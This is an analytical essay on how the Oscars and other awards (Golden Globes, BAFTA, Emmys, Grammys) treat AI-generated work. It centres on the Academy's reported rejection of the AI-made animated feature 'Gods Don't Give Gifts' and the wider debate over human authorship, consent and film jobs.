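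*Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the film was made, drawing on an account of a making-of documentary. The crew prepared visual references, worked out the action and recorded the voices before writing a prompt. They could throw out a version because of a mistimed gesture or a glance in the wrong direction. If the generated footage didn't match the recorded voice, the editor recut the picture or the sound.

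Fable's plans to enter the film, put up billboards and hold advance screenings for Academy members became public in October, according to Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026). The site predicted that the film would not be nominated because so many animators hate AI, and doubted whether the Animation Branch would even find it eligible.

On 23 November the Academy published its list of 38 eligible animated features without *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, and by that afternoon IndieWire had reported that the Animation Branch had rejected the film. Absence from the list alone doesn't prove a refusal. Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026) noted that *The Angry Birds Movie 3* is also missing, apparently because Paramount never entered it.

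The film opened in Los Angeles eleven days later, on 4 December. It runs there until 10 December, the seven days a film needed last year to qualify for the Oscars, and a wide release is due on 22 January 2027. Saatchi is still presenting it to cinemas as animation because that feels more natural to the team.

### Who gave the reason

The reported reason for the refusal is that the film fell outside the Academy's definition, which requires people to create the movement "by any human means". Cartoon Contender took this from IndieWire. Popular AI attributed the same finding to the branch's committee, but its source was Animation World Network, which also cited IndieWire, so all three accounts rest on IndieWire's report.

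The Academy's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* lists only titles, and none of the accounts that repeat IndieWire's report quotes a letter or a spokesperson, so it isn't clear whether this reason came from the Academy, the filmmakers or reporters.

The reason is still plausible, because the other possible grounds look weak. Last year's rules, for example, let no more than 15% of a film appear outside cinemas before its release. That could matter for a director who started online, but nobody has reported that London's feature broke the limit. The uncertainty matters more to other filmmakers than to Fable. If the committee did give this reason, it has begun to interpret "human means", but if it only left the film off the list, others can learn only that this film failed.

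### Why the acting and writing rules didn't decide the matter

The acting and writing clauses don't apply to the animated feature award, which honours a whole film. The eligibility of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* in that category therefore didn't depend on whether a person or a chatbot wrote its script.

The voices would matter for an acting award, but they also hardly matter under the animation definition, because the committee has to ask who created the movement. According to Popular AI, the musician Grimes, who plays an aristocrat, recorded her lines at home in Los Angeles, helped to design the character's mask and authorised the use of her likeness without payment, while generative AI supplied the face and the movement.

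Best Animated Feature already had its own eligibility condition before the new clauses. In May, Creative Bloq thought that generative AI would not make a film ineligible for the category, which was a fair conclusion from the new clauses alone.

### How the Academy defines animation

Until recently the Academy defined animation by technique. The Academy's (2024) rules for the 97th Oscars required animators to create the movement and the characters' performances frame by frame. The rules accepted computer animation as a technique but did not count motion capture by itself as animation. A generator that produces a whole clip from one prompt would also have fit that definition poorly.

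The current definition of animation dates from April 2025. In the rules for the 98th awards, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences dropped the list of techniques and required movement that gives characters or objects "the illusion of life". It added that live action captures its crucial movement "at speed", while animation is "the craft of human creation and manipulation of images". The "any human means" sentence also appears in the 99th rules, as quoted by Cartoon Contender, so at least that part is still in force.

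The Academy probably chose the word "human" in "any human means" on purpose, because it introduced the definition in the same rulebook as its first wording on generative AI and also added "human" to the visual effects rule there. The definition doesn't mention AI, though, and the phrase could just be meant to include every technique from clay to computers.

Animation must also involve the primary subject or subjects for at least 75% of the running time, excluding credits. Most earlier refusals depended on that threshold. Cartoon Contender listed *Arthur and the Invisibles*, *Yogi Bear* and *The Smurfs*, all mixtures of live action and animation that fell short of it. A committee can settle such cases by timing the footage once it knows which characters are animated. Timing can't settle the case of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, because either nearly all of its running time is animation or none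 of it is.

### Whether directing a generator is a human means

The word "any" helps Fable. Computer animators have let software produce most of their frames for decades. An animator poses a character's arm at the beginning and end of a wave, and the program calculates the positions in between. Programs also simulate hair, cloth and water without anyone posing them. Pixar's *Elemental* (2023) went further by using a machine-learning method called neural style transfer on its fire characters, as Cartoon Contender pointed out. London calls his own imagery "a new form of CGI", and his crew includes people credited as animation leads. They decided what each character should do and rejected versions that didn't match. Fable can argue that this is creating movement, with a more powerful tool than earlier animators had.

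The comparison with computer animation is weakest for the movement of the main characters, where the definition is most demanding. An animator who wants a hand to rise later can delay the movement by four frames and leave everything else unchanged. She sets the poses and the timing, and the program only fills in the movement between them. If she asks an AI generator for a wave, she gets an arm movement, a speed and perhaps a tilt of the head that she never specified. She can reject the result and try again, but rejecting some versions doesn't make her the creator of the one she accepts.

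Simulated hair is not enough to support the argument. Nobody poses each strand, but the hair follows a head that somebody posed, and a character's performance rarely depends on it. A closer comparison for London is the director of a hand-drawn film, who may control every scene without drawing a frame. But such a film counts as animation because other people drew it, and the director's instructions alone would not be enough.

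Motion capture separates two parts of the definition, because a human actor makes the movement but sensors record it instead of an animator creating it. The 2024 rules did not accept motion capture by itself as animation, and the current rules, which contrast animation with movement captured "at speed", seem to lead to the same result. The Academy has still rewarded films that combine capture with animators' work. *Happy Feet* (2006), in which penguins dance to captured steps, won this award.

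*Gods Don't Give Gifts* has the opposite problem. No camera recorded its characters, so their movement is newly created, but it is doubtful that a person created it. Filming actors and having software redraw them might not have solved this for Fable, because the committee could have treated the result as motion capture. It would have been safer to have animators pose rough figures and set their timing, and to use the generator only to add skin, clothes and light.

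| Technique | Where the main characters' movement comes from | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing or stop-motion | People draw or pose each step | Animation |
| Computer animation | People set the poses and timing, and software fills in the rest | Animation |
| Motion capture alone | An actor moves and sensors record it | Not animation |
| Prompting a generator | People describe the movement and choose among the results | Not animation, according to the reported ruling |
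| A generator that adds detail to posed figures | People set the poses and timing | Probably animation |

The 98th rules describe animation as involving the "creation and manipulation" of images. Fable's best textual argument may be that its crew constantly manipulated images, but cutting and rejecting clips doesn't create them. Rule Two's neutrality towards AI tools doesn't settle the question either, since a film must also meet the special rules of its category.

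The refusal therefore looks right on the wording, but it is open to dispute. If the crew's blocking before each prompt included detailed movement and the generator followed it closely, Fable has a much better case than the description "AI-generated" suggests. The sixty-hour weeks are less relevant, because a crew could spend that time writing prompts.

Films that combine animators' work with AI output will be harder to judge. Suppose animators pose the heroine of a 100-minute film for 80 minutes, and a generator produces her movement for the other 20. The film passes the 75% test if the committee counts by the minute. If the animators and the generator both contributed to every shot, the committee can't divide the minutes between them. Cartoon Contender called the definition too vague and wanted the branch to draw a line for AI like the one for live action. A percentage would help with the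 first kind of film but not the second.

### The planned appeal

According to Popular AI, Saatchi and London said they planned to appeal, and Fable intended to continue its awards campaign either way. No outcome of the appeal had been reported by 5 December. Inquisitr's coverage of the opening still described the film as ineligible.

Fable may not be able to appeal. The Academy's rules for the 98th Oscars stated that "No appeals are permitted", and the animated feature rule mentioned an appeal only for producers whom the Producers Guild had turned down as nominees. If that ban on appeals still applies, Fable has no right to a new hearing, but it can ask for one. The Animation Branch's executive committee resolves questions of eligibility in the category, and nothing in those rules prevented it from changing its mind.

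Fable could also argue to the Awards Committee that the Academy should accept generated images in animation because it accepts them in visual effects. The reply would be that visual effects, unlike animation, has no definition of who must create the movement. A lawsuit would be a poor alternative, because American courts rarely second-guess how private organisations apply their own rules.

Little time remains before nominations voting, which runs from 11 to 15 January. Under last year's rules, the accountants didn't count votes for films missing from the official list, so campaigning can't win the film an animated feature nomination unless the committee reverses its decision. Fable probably can't wait for a more favourable definition either. Last year's rules also made a film that entered any category ineligible for all categories in later years, so the wide release in January wouldn't give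 it a second chance.

### "Apollo 10½" and the value of a stated reason

Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* (2022), about a boy's fantasies at the time of the Moon landing, is the most encouraging precedent for Fable. Its makers filmed actors and, for some of the work, used rotoscoping, in which animators draw over live-action footage. The Academy's committee objected to the use of live action. It wrote that it did not feel the techniques met the definition of animation, according to GamesRadar's *Richard Linklater speaks out after the Academy rejects Apollo 10 ½*.

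The *Apollo 10 1/2* filmmakers knew the Academy's objection, so they could answer it. They argued that less than 20% of the film used rotoscoping, and only for characters' outlines. In Cartoon Brew's *Filmmakers React As Academy Claims ‘Apollo 10 1/2’ Isn’t An Animated Film*, they described animators drawing the movement and performances frame by frame, and denied that an "automatic process" had produced the film.

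The Academy's refusal of *Apollo 10 ½* became public on 7 October 2022 and the reversal on 9 November, according to Ruimy (2022), in *Richard Linklater's ‘Apollo 10 ½’ Now Deemed Eligible by Oscar's Animation Branch*. The Academy explained that the committee had reviewed background materials from the filmmakers. GamesRadar's *After being rejected by the Academy, Richard Linklater's Apollo 10 ½* reported that the Academy accepted *Marcel the Shell with Shoes On* and the animated documentary *Eternal Spring* in the same statement. These three reversals suggest that the committee reconsiders when filmmakers show it how they worked.

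The precedent helps Fable much more with procedure than with substance. Linklater's side won after insisting that people had drawn the movement, not software. Fable would have to defend almost the opposite. It also has less time, because the Academy has already published this year's list. If the committee gave it no detailed reasons, Fable apparently has less to respond to as well.

No Film School objected to the first *Apollo 10½* decision on broader grounds, arguing that committees that define animation are telling the industry what it should and should not make. That overstates the power of an award, since a film can open in cinemas without one, as *Gods Don't Give Gifts* did. A prize for animation also needs a definition, or any film could enter.

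The Academy can also refuse an achievement without explaining why. In late November 2026, in a case that didn't involve AI, it ruled the score of Tony Gilroy's film *Behemoth!* ineligible and gave no public reason. The music rules set several conditions, including a minimum share of original music, and an outsider can't tell which one the committee applied. The decision therefore gives composers very little guidance for next year's scores. Animators who want to use AI in part of a film are in much the same position after the Fable case, except that a press report has supplied a likely reason.

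### The awards still open to the film

The refusal in the animated feature category did not exclude *Gods Don't Give Gifts* from other Oscar categories. Last year's rules treated those categories separately, and the reported ground for the refusal applies only to animation. Fable would have had to submit a general entry form by 12 November as well as the animated one. The Academy already required both forms from animated entries for the 96th awards.

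With that form in place, the film could compete for directing, editing and sound, and for original screenplay if London and Batchelor wrote the script themselves. The voice actors could compete for acting awards if the committee accepted a voice paired with a generated face as a performance. The film could compete for music and Best Picture only if the filmmakers met those awards' extra requirements, and for visual effects only if it was among the 20 films already chosen. It could not compete for makeup and hairstyling, which covers only physical work.

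None of these is a realistic prospect for the feature. The ruling could have more serious consequences for short films. The animated short rule for the 98th awards used the same "any human means" definition, while a live action short has to come primarily from practical photography. If the branch treats a fully generated short drama as it reportedly treated Fable's feature, the short would fail both conditions and, unlike the feature, have no other Oscar to compete for.

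## AI rules at other awards and festivals

A film that competes for the Oscars usually competes for the Golden Globes and the BAFTA Film Awards in the same winter, and a song from it may compete for a Grammy. All of these awards now have rules on AI, but the rules differ a lot. A producer who used a cloned voice for one scene has to describe it in writing to enter the Golden Globes, but doesn't have to mention it to BAFTA, the British film and television academy, unless asked.

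The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, announced its rule in June 2023, according to Michigan Public's *And the award goes to AI ft. humans* (2023). The other awards' rules are new. The Emmys' statement appears in the Television Academy's *78th Emmy Awards 2025-2026 Rules and Procedures* (2026), whose current version dates from January. BAFTA (2026) announced its film clause on 22 July after consulting the industry. The table compares the Emmy and BAFTA provisions with the Golden Globes (2026) rules, last updated on 30 July, and the Recording Academy's *Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026).

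| Award | Test | Compulsory disclosure? | Who decides | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Globes | Human direction, judgement and authorship must remain primary | Yes, for any generative AI in the production | The Eligibility Committee, whose decision is final | Ineligibility, including for failing to supply requested information |
| Grammys | Human authorship must be meaningful and relevant to the category | The entry process includes a question about AI | The Recording Academy, at its sole discretion | Disqualification, or loss of a nomination or award |
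| BAFTA Film Awards | The awards honour "outstanding human achievement", with no stated minimum | Only on request | The Film Committee | Loss of an entry or nomination, for example for false information |
| Emmys (2026) | Recognition centres on "human storytelling", with no stated minimum | Only on request | The Awards Committee | None specific to AI, but ineligible entries face disqualification at any stage |

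### How much human work an entry needs

The least demanding rules exclude only work that AI made entirely. The Recording Academy, for example, bars work with no human authorship from every category. On its own, this rule would exclude the unedited output of a music generator, but a person could get around it by rewriting a single line.

The Recording Academy requires the human contribution to be "more than de minimis", which it defines as not so minor that it merits disregard. The contribution must also be to the part of the work that the category rewards, so a human-written lyric doesn't help an AI-generated vocal qualify for a performance award. People who contribute AI material can't win an award for that part of the work.

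The Golden Globes require the core creative contributions in each craft to come primarily from credited people, and AI may only support them. "Primarily" suggests more than half, though the rules give no figure. A performance is ineligible if AI substantially generated it. The committee judges this by the performer's expression, movement and vocal delivery, not by screen time alone. De-aging is acceptable if the underlying performance is still the actor's.

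The Globes' definitions settle some questions that the Oscar clause leaves open. Adrien Brody's corrected Hungarian in *The Brutalist* would almost certainly pass, as long as the producers disclosed it. The performer must also have consented to the AI alteration as well as the original acting. The Globes exclude performances generated from anyone's likeness or voice without authorisation, whether or not the film credits that person, while the Oscar clause requires consent only from the humans who performed the role.

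Gizmodo's *The Golden Globes’ AI Rules Are Way Less Strict Than the Oscars’* is right about screenplays. A script with a few generated scenes could easily meet the Globes' "primarily" human standard, while an Oscar committee might hesitate to call it human-authored. But the Globes also apply that standard to directing, music and animation, where the Oscars have no general human-authorship test. A composer who generated most of a score would find it harder to qualify at the Globes than at the Oscars.

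Some of the Globes' other conditions also exclude work that the Oscars might accept. Roles in which the actor's face isn't visible can't compete for acting awards. This rules out voice roles and probably also Andy Serkis as Gollum and Guy Henry in *Rogue One*, where the audience saw Peter Cushing's face instead of Henry's. Directors must have carried out the traditional directing functions "in connection with original photography", which a fully generated film doesn't have.

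*Gods Don't Give Gifts* would probably not meet the Golden Globes' definition of animation, which requires an animator to directly create or control the performance. BAFTA requires only that a film be mostly animated and have a significant number of animated major characters, so an AI-generated film is much more likely to count as animation there, though it would still need a proper British cinema release.

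A minimum human share still allows a lot of AI-generated material. If people wrote 60% of a score and software generated the rest, the composer could plausibly meet the Globes' requirement. The committee would also usually have to rely on the entrant to report the proportions.

### Compulsory disclosure

Every Golden Globes entry must describe any generative AI used anywhere in producing the finished work, including any used to change a credited performer's face or voice. The rule makes no exception for minor uses, so read literally, it applies even when a sound editor uses AI to generate two seconds of missing room noise.

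Disclosure doesn't exclude any work by itself. Its main benefit is that a producer has to find out whether and how AI was used before filling in the form, which should uncover many uses that nobody was trying to hide. It won't catch a screenwriter who lies, or an outside engineer who clones a voice and tells no one. The Globes committee can reject entry forms with significant factual errors, but only if it discovers them.

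The disclosure may also affect the same film's Oscar campaign. Films had to be on the Globes' viewing platform by 2 December, weeks before voting for Oscar nominations opens. A producer who has told the Globes about a cloned voice would find it hard to give a different account if the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences asks in January.

### Leaving the decision to voters

BAFTA's AI clause is similar to the Oscars' Rule Two. The awards recognise human achievement in "originating, shaping and realising the final artistic outcome", whatever tools people used, and BAFTA may request information where AI is relevant. The clause is in the rulebook's data collection section, next to questions about diversity and sustainability. This is an unusual place for an eligibility test, which suggests that BAFTA mostly expects its members to weigh AI use when they vote.

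The Film Committee still makes the final decision on eligibility, so it could reject a generated performance even without a specific rule against one. BAFTA also accepts formal appeals for films and individuals that fall outside the rules, with supporting statements from the producers and the people concerned. For this year's awards, appeals about films and categories closed on 29 October, and those about individual candidates closed on 19 November. The Oscars allowed no appeals last year.

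BAFTA can withdraw an entry or nomination if the entrant gave false information or used "duplicitous and/or illegal methods" to make the work. An actor whose voice a studio had secretly cloned could reasonably argue that the studio had used such methods. BAFTA's television awards use nearly the same AI clause as its film awards, according to Televisual. WN Hub reported that BAFTA may ask games entrants for detailed credits and evidence of human creativity and development, which gives them a better idea of which records to keep than the film clause does.

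The Emmys' statement on AI is two sentences long. The A.V. Club's *The Emmys reserve the right to ask if you used AI* pointed out that the statement specifies no consequences, even for excessive use. The statement rarely matters to Oscar contenders because the Television Academy excludes from the Emmys any Oscar nominee and any non-documentary film that has been on the Oscars' viewing platform.

Letting voters decide how to treat AI use avoids an arbitrary cut-off and allows them to reward an unusual work that a strict rule would exclude. It also means that any use of AI can get through if voters like the work enough or don't know about the AI. BAFTA has 8,300 film voters, and few of them will know how a particular screenwriter worked.

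### How the Grammys have applied their rule

Within months, the Grammys had to apply their rule to a difficult case. An anonymous musician called Ghostwriter had written "Heart on My Sleeve" and used AI to make the vocals sound like Drake and the Weeknd. The song was a contender for two songwriting awards, Song of the Year and Best Rap Song. Harvey Mason Jr., the Recording Academy's chief executive, at first said it was eligible on the creative side because a human had written it.

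The Recording Academy's CEO soon reversed himself and said the AI Drake song was not eligible for a Grammy, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz noted in *Digital Disharmony* (September 2023). The song was excluded because its vocals weren't "legally obtained", according to Roth's *AI Drake song ‘not eligible’ for a Grammy, Academy CEO says*. The best-known AI exclusion at the Grammys was therefore based on a lack of permission, not a lack of human authorship.

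According to Stereogum, Mason has since indicated that similar imitations would probably still be disqualified because they use another artist's likeness. The current rulebook requires recordings to be non-infringing and entrants to have permission for any copyrighted work they use. But American copyright law doesn't protect the sound of a voice, so an imitation that copied no recording might be hard to exclude under that wording alone.

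The Beatles' "Now and Then" (2023), which was made with the help of machine learning, won the Grammy for Best Rock Performance in 2025. John Lennon, who died in 1980, had sung it on a home demo, and the software separated his voice from the piano so that the surviving Beatles could finish the record. It recovered singing that Lennon had done, whereas the AI version of Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave* plays a part he never filmed. A film that used AI to restore a dead actor's damaged scenes would have a much better claim to a human performance.

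For mixed works, the Recording Academy judges each contribution separately. If AI performs the lead vocal, the record can't compete for performance but can compete for songwriting, according to Rolling Stone India. If a human sings an AI-written song, the record can compete for performance but not for songwriting. Mason was stricter about backing vocals in the spring of 2026, saying in The Verge's *AI is blowing up music. How should the Grammys handle it?* that a song with AI backing vocals wouldn't win for performance. Under the rulebook, a human lead singer would seem to provide more than enough human performance.

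The minimum human share is also unclear. In a 2023 interview, BusinessGhana's *Grammys CEO Breaks Down Rules Around AI Recordings*, Mason agreed that the human part of a song had to be larger than the AI part, then described the much lower "de minimis" standard. In 2026 he said the human contribution only had to be shown to be more than tiny. A songwriter who wrote a third of the words and music would fail the majority requirement but probably meet the lower standard. The Recording Academy's *Changes Reflect Annual Member-Driven Process And Today's Growing Music Ecosystem* (2026) lists no change to the AI rule that might have settled this.

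Enforcement depends heavily on entrants' honesty. The Grammys received about 24,000 entries last year. The Recording Academy says staff check each entry's eligibility before more than 300 experts review its category. Mason told The Verge that the organisers ask entrants whether they used AI and largely take their word for it. Committees can request documents but don't always get them. TechRepublic's *Grammys’ New AI Guidelines Seek Authenticity But Uncertainty Remains* objected that musicians could use AI heavily but admit to using only a little.

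That objection is hard to dismiss, because Mason says AI is used in nearly every pop and R&B session he attends. Musicians use it for chord progressions and drum loops, or to write a second verse that matches the first. "Heart on My Sleeve" was famous for its use of AI, so its exclusion doesn't show that the Grammys can catch someone who hides their use of it.

The Grammys' experience suggests that the Oscars' acting clause will be much easier to enforce than the writing clause. A film crew sees the actors work, whereas one person can write a screenplay, like a song, alone on a laptop. Performances should also be easier to check because the Oscars consider hundreds of features a year, while the Grammys consider thousands of recordings.

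### Two films at five awards

The table shows the likely results for two hypothetical films. In the first, AI generates the face, voice and movement of an actor who died before filming, with his estate's permission. In the second, humans play every role, but the writer started from an AI-generated draft, reordered it and rewrote a third of the dialogue. The Emmy results are for television films made the same way, and the Grammy results are for a song from each film.

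| Award | The dead actor's performance | The AI-assisted script |
|---|---|---|
| Oscars | Ineligible, because no human performed the role | Probably ineligible. The actors can still compete |
| Golden Globes | Ineligible, because AI generated the performance | Probably ineligible. The actors can probably still compete |
| BAFTA Film Awards | Probably ineligible, but no AI rule expressly excludes it | Uncertain. The committee may leave it to voters |
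| Emmys | Uncertain, but hard to justify as an individual's achievement | Uncertain. The committee may leave it to voters |
| Grammys | If AI generated his singing, no performance award. A human-written song can compete for songwriting | The script doesn't matter. A lyric written the same way could pass |

The awards mostly agree on how to treat a digitally recreated dead actor. The Emmys let next of kin enter a deceased relative's work, but this doesn't turn a digital recreation into the relative's performance. The awards would differ more over a human stand-in performing beneath the actor's digital face. The stand-in might be eligible for an Oscar or a BAFTA, but not for a Golden Globe, because the audience never sees their face.

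The awards' rules differ more on scripts. A writer who rewrote a third of an AI-generated draft has made a far from trivial contribution, so a lyric written this way could meet the Grammys' standard. It's much harder to argue that a screenplay written this way came primarily from the writer, as the Globes require. BAFTA could nominate the writer if its committee didn't intervene and enough members voted for the script.

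The script could also hurt the rest of the film's chances more at the Globes than at the Oscars. At the Globes, a film must generally be eligible for a Best Motion Picture award before its actors, director or composer can compete, and human authorship must remain primary "throughout the production process". If the committee ruled the whole film ineligible because of the generated draft, the human cast could not compete either. The committee will more likely exclude only the script, since the rules assess each craft separately.

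A top prize at a festival such as Cannes, Venice or Toronto can now qualify a film for the international feature Oscar, according to Africanews' *The Oscars are drawing a new line on artificial intelligence* (2026). A festival jury could therefore help a film with a largely generated script qualify for that category, even if the script was ineligible for a writing award.

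## Arguments for and against the rules

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has said little about why it adopted the acting and writing conditions, and its press release gives no reasons for them. Arguments for the rules come mostly from interviews with the Academy's leaders and from supporters, some of whom expect the rules to do more than the Academy has promised.

### What the rules are meant to do

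The rules' main stated purpose is to honour people. Rottenberg reported that the Academy described the changes as part of a "commitment to honoring human authorship and artistry". The Academy's president, Lynette Howell Taylor, told the Associated Press that "humans have to be at the center of the creative process", according to the Daily Herald. Its chief executive, Bill Kramer, had said before the rules came out that "we only give Oscars out to humans", in an interview quoted by the blog Winsome Marketing.

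One argument for the rules is that an Oscar honors a person for doing something difficult, and an AI-generated performance has no actor to honor. This argument would apply even if AI acted well, just as a marathon excludes cyclists even though they would finish sooner.

The consent condition suggests that the rules are also meant to protect performers' control over their faces and voices. The Next Web plausibly described the rules as extending a principle of the actors' 2023 contract from labour to artistic recognition. The protection is modest, since under this clause a studio that copies an actor without permission loses only the chance of an acting nomination.

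Supporters also said the rules would protect jobs, a third purpose that Howell Taylor and Kramer didn't claim when they spoke to the Associated Press. Michigan Public reported that commenters on The Shade Room, a celebrity feed on Instagram, widely praised the "human-only" move for this reason. They share the fear, described by China Daily (2026), that studios will replace workers with AI to cut costs.

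Howell Taylor said at the Tokyo International Film Festival in October that AI was already part of visual effects and post-production and that new technology could improve the audience's experience, according to a summary in 凤凰网's *奥斯卡定调：AI只是工具，人类才是主角* (2026). She also said that the Academy's AI rules must address copyright, but the current clauses do little about it. They don't cover whether an AI company had permission to use the films and scripts that trained its software.

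### The comparison with sound, colour and computer imagery

The Academy told NPR that its rules had always evolved with technologies such as sound, colour and computer-generated imagery, and that AI was no different, according to Michigan Public.

The history partly supports this, since the Academy has had to decide more than once whether work made with a new technology should compete against work made without it. At the first awards, in 1929, it kept *The Jazz Singer* out of the competition for best film because it thought a talking picture had an unfair advantage over silent ones, and gave Warner Bros. a special award instead. In most years from 1939 to 1966, it gave separate cinematography awards for colour and black-and-white films.

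Comparing AI to the arrival of sound and colour is a good defence of Rule Two, which treats AI as another tool. It is a much weaker defence of the acting clause, which exists because AI can produce a performance with no actor behind it. Actors and cinematographers who adopted sound and colour were still doing the acting and cinematography themselves.

### Reactions from unions, companies and filmmakers

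SAG-AFTRA declined to comment and the Writers Guild of America West didn't immediately respond, according to *And the Oscar Does Not Go to… AI ‘Actors’ and AI-Written Screenplays*, which added that SAG-AFTRA has similar rules for its own Actor Awards. Particle6, the company behind Tilly Norwood, didn't immediately respond to NPR. Its chief executive, Eline van der Velden, had earlier called AI performers a "more ethical way to perform" and urged human actors to "future-proof" themselves with AI, according to Vitrina's *Tilly Norwood Creator Doubles Down on AI ‘Actors’*.

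The critic Kayleigh Donaldson of Pajiba welcomed the rules and predicted that other awards bodies would have to follow or look foolish. In July, BAFTA announced an AI clause for its film awards, but the clause is softer than the Oscar rules and sets no minimum human contribution.

Two weeks after the announcement, filmmakers at Cannes disagreed about AI in general. Peter Jackson said AI was "no different from other special effects", and Demi Moore, a member of the jury, called fighting it "a battle we will lose", according to Newsday (2026). James Gray was unworried because he didn't think AI would come close to the human soul within our children's lifetimes. Jackson's position fits the Academy's treatment of visual effects well, but it doesn't settle whether an AI-generated performance should win Best Actor.

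### Excluding performances that nobody would have nominated

One person quoted by Creative Bloq complained that the rules remove only purely generated films that "were never really gonna win in the first place". This is probably true for acting at the moment, because actors choose the acting nominees and their union has condemned Norwood.

A rule can be useful before anyone breaks it. If the Academy had waited until a popular film with a generated lead was competing, any decision would have looked like a verdict on that film. The Next Web made a similar point about timing, and predicted that generated performances would become indistinguishable from human ones within several years. It is also easier to agree on a rule before anyone has spent $20 million on an awards campaign for a film that would break it.

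The objection is wrong about screenplays. Voters know that Norwood isn't a person, but they can't tell when a credited writer started from an AI-generated draft. Such a script could have won a nomination under the old rules without anyone noticing. The screenplay rule will be hard to enforce because writers can hide the use of AI from the committee too.

### Leaving most AI use alone

The Post's *The Oscars bans AI in acting and writing categories. Is it enough?* objected that the rules don't protect visual effects, concept art, production design or music, where AI already does work that people used to do. One person in Creative Bloq thought purely generated films would never have won anyway, and complained that a film could still win with AI in every background role.

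Daniel Binns defended the rules' narrow scope in comments published by RMIT, calling it an honest acknowledgment that AI is already deeply embedded in filmmaking. A total ban would cover ordinary editing software, so either most films would be excluded or everyone would learn to ignore the ban.

That is a good reply to anyone who wants a total ban, but it doesn't explain why a screenplay must be human-authored and a score need not be. The Academy could have required human authorship of the music while still letting an engineer use AI to remove traffic noise, much as the Golden Globes apply a "primarily" human standard in each craft. Internal politics is a more likely explanation. Kramer said that the visual effects branch feels "very differently" about AI from the writers' branch, and the branches largely shape the rules for their own awards. This may be a sensible way to run an organisation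 of 11,000 people, but the resulting limits on AI reflect the preferences of each craft as well as any principle about art.

### Encouraging people to hide their use of AI

Producers had reasons to keep quiet about AI before the new rules. According to PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026), many people believed that *The Brutalist* lost Best Picture because its editor admitted using AI, and Hollywood has since said little about its use of AI. That belief may still influence producers, although nobody can confirm it because the ballots are secret, and Adrien Brody won Best Actor for the film after the admission.

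The Ankler's *The Oscars' AI Lie*, written before the May announcement, described the disclosure rules then in force as "don't ask, don't tell". Its best example was *Sinners*, which had 16 nominations. Michael B. Jordan played twins in the film, and the effects work on his performance included REVIZE, a set of machine-learning tools for replacing faces. Nobody had to tell voters that these tools were used. Jordan went on to win Best Actor, and he would almost certainly be eligible under the new rules too, because he played both parts.

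The new conditions make it riskier for some people to admit using AI. A screenwriter who admits to using a chatbot now risks losing eligibility, rather than just votes as in 2025. The vagueness of "human-authored" most affects writers who used a chatbot only a little, because they can't know whether the committee would accept their scripts.

The Academy's new right to ask questions discourages secrecy, but only once somebody has a doubt. A published list of uses that never affect eligibility, such as research, spelling corrections and noise removal, would probably do more, because people could disclose them without fear. Secrecy also isn't universal. Japan Today's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* described studios using AI more and more openly while insisting that the creative process remains untouched, which is the kind of use the Oscar rules make safest to admit.

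### Excluding a new art form

AI enthusiasts quoted by Creative Bloq called the Academy's position "anti-innovation", and one described it as "institutionalized bio-elitism". A more serious objection is that people are learning to make a new kind of film, which the Academy is judging by the crafts of traditional filmmaking. Semafor's *Filmmakers tout AI’s use in Hollywood at the other film festival* reports that an AI film festival in Venice received more than 3,000 submissions and chose ten finalists. Catherine Hardwicke, the director of *Twilight* and one of the festival's jurors, said that every director she had spoken to in recent months was curious about AI.

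Steven Soderbergh thinks somebody with creative credibility needs to go much further with AI. "How do you know where the line is until somebody crosses it?" he asked at Cannes. Most critics there scorned the imagery he had made with Meta's software for a documentary about John Lennon.

Under the Oscar rules, a generated film can still open in cinemas, win prizes elsewhere and compete for some Oscars. It can't win an acting award if nobody acted, just as a photograph can't win a watercolour prize, however good it is. If AI films become a distinct art, the Academy could create an award for them, though it has been slow to do this before. It gave *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* (1937) an honorary award but didn't present a competitive award for animated features until 2002.

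The Japanese director Koji Fukada raised a deeper objection to AI art at Cannes, saying that using AI skips the process through which artists come to understand the world (FBC News, 2026). This is persuasive about someone who types a request and accepts the first result, but less so about the crew of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, whose year of work was also a process, though different from drawing. The objection about new art forms is therefore strongest in animation, where the Academy reportedly refused that film, and weakest in acting.

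### Joining consent to human performance

The acting clause combines human performance and consent in a single test, though they matter for different reasons. Human performance matters because the award is for acting, and consent matters because people should control what others do with their work. A role can also meet one requirement without the other. Val Kilmer agreed to a part that he never performed, while a studio could reuse an actor's recorded movements without permission.

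Van der Velden's claim about ethics shows how much the two values differ. Suppose a company trained a synthetic performer only on recordings that actors had gladly licensed for the purpose. Nobody would have to do a dangerous stunt or an uncomfortable nude scene. The company would have a respectable ethical case, but the character would still be ineligible because no human played it.

Because the rule requires both human performance and consent, an actor can lose a nomination if a studio alters the performance without permission. The actor could keep the nomination by agreeing to the change afterwards, but this gives the actor a reason to forgive the studio.

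Supporters can reply that an award shouldn't reward work obtained unfairly, however good it is. That is reasonable when the prize would go to whoever behaved badly. But here the Academy could protect actors better by always requiring a human performance and letting an actor who gave one stay eligible even if they object to what the studio did with it.

### Film jobs

One argument for the rules is that they protect jobs in an industry that has been losing them. The Post reported that Los Angeles had lost more than 40,000 entertainment jobs in three years, probably a quarter of the city's total, but it gave no source. It also reported that Disney laid off more than a thousand people in April 2026. They included Marvel's visual development team, whose director, Andy Park, had worked on more than 40 films in 16 years.

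Those numbers don't isolate the effect of AI. In the same three years, there were two long strikes, streaming companies cut spending, and productions moved to places with better tax incentives. The Post doesn't show that AI caused the Disney layoffs either.

The consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers in late 2023 for *Future Unscripted* (2024), a report on AI's effect on entertainment jobs. Three-quarters said that generative AI had already helped their divisions to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs. The consultancy estimated that the technology would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs over three years. The forecast relied on managers' expectations, and "disrupt" covers much more than dismissal. Groups representing artists also commissioned the work. The survey is evidence that managers saw AI as a way to use fewer people, but it can't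 show how many jobs had been lost by 2026.

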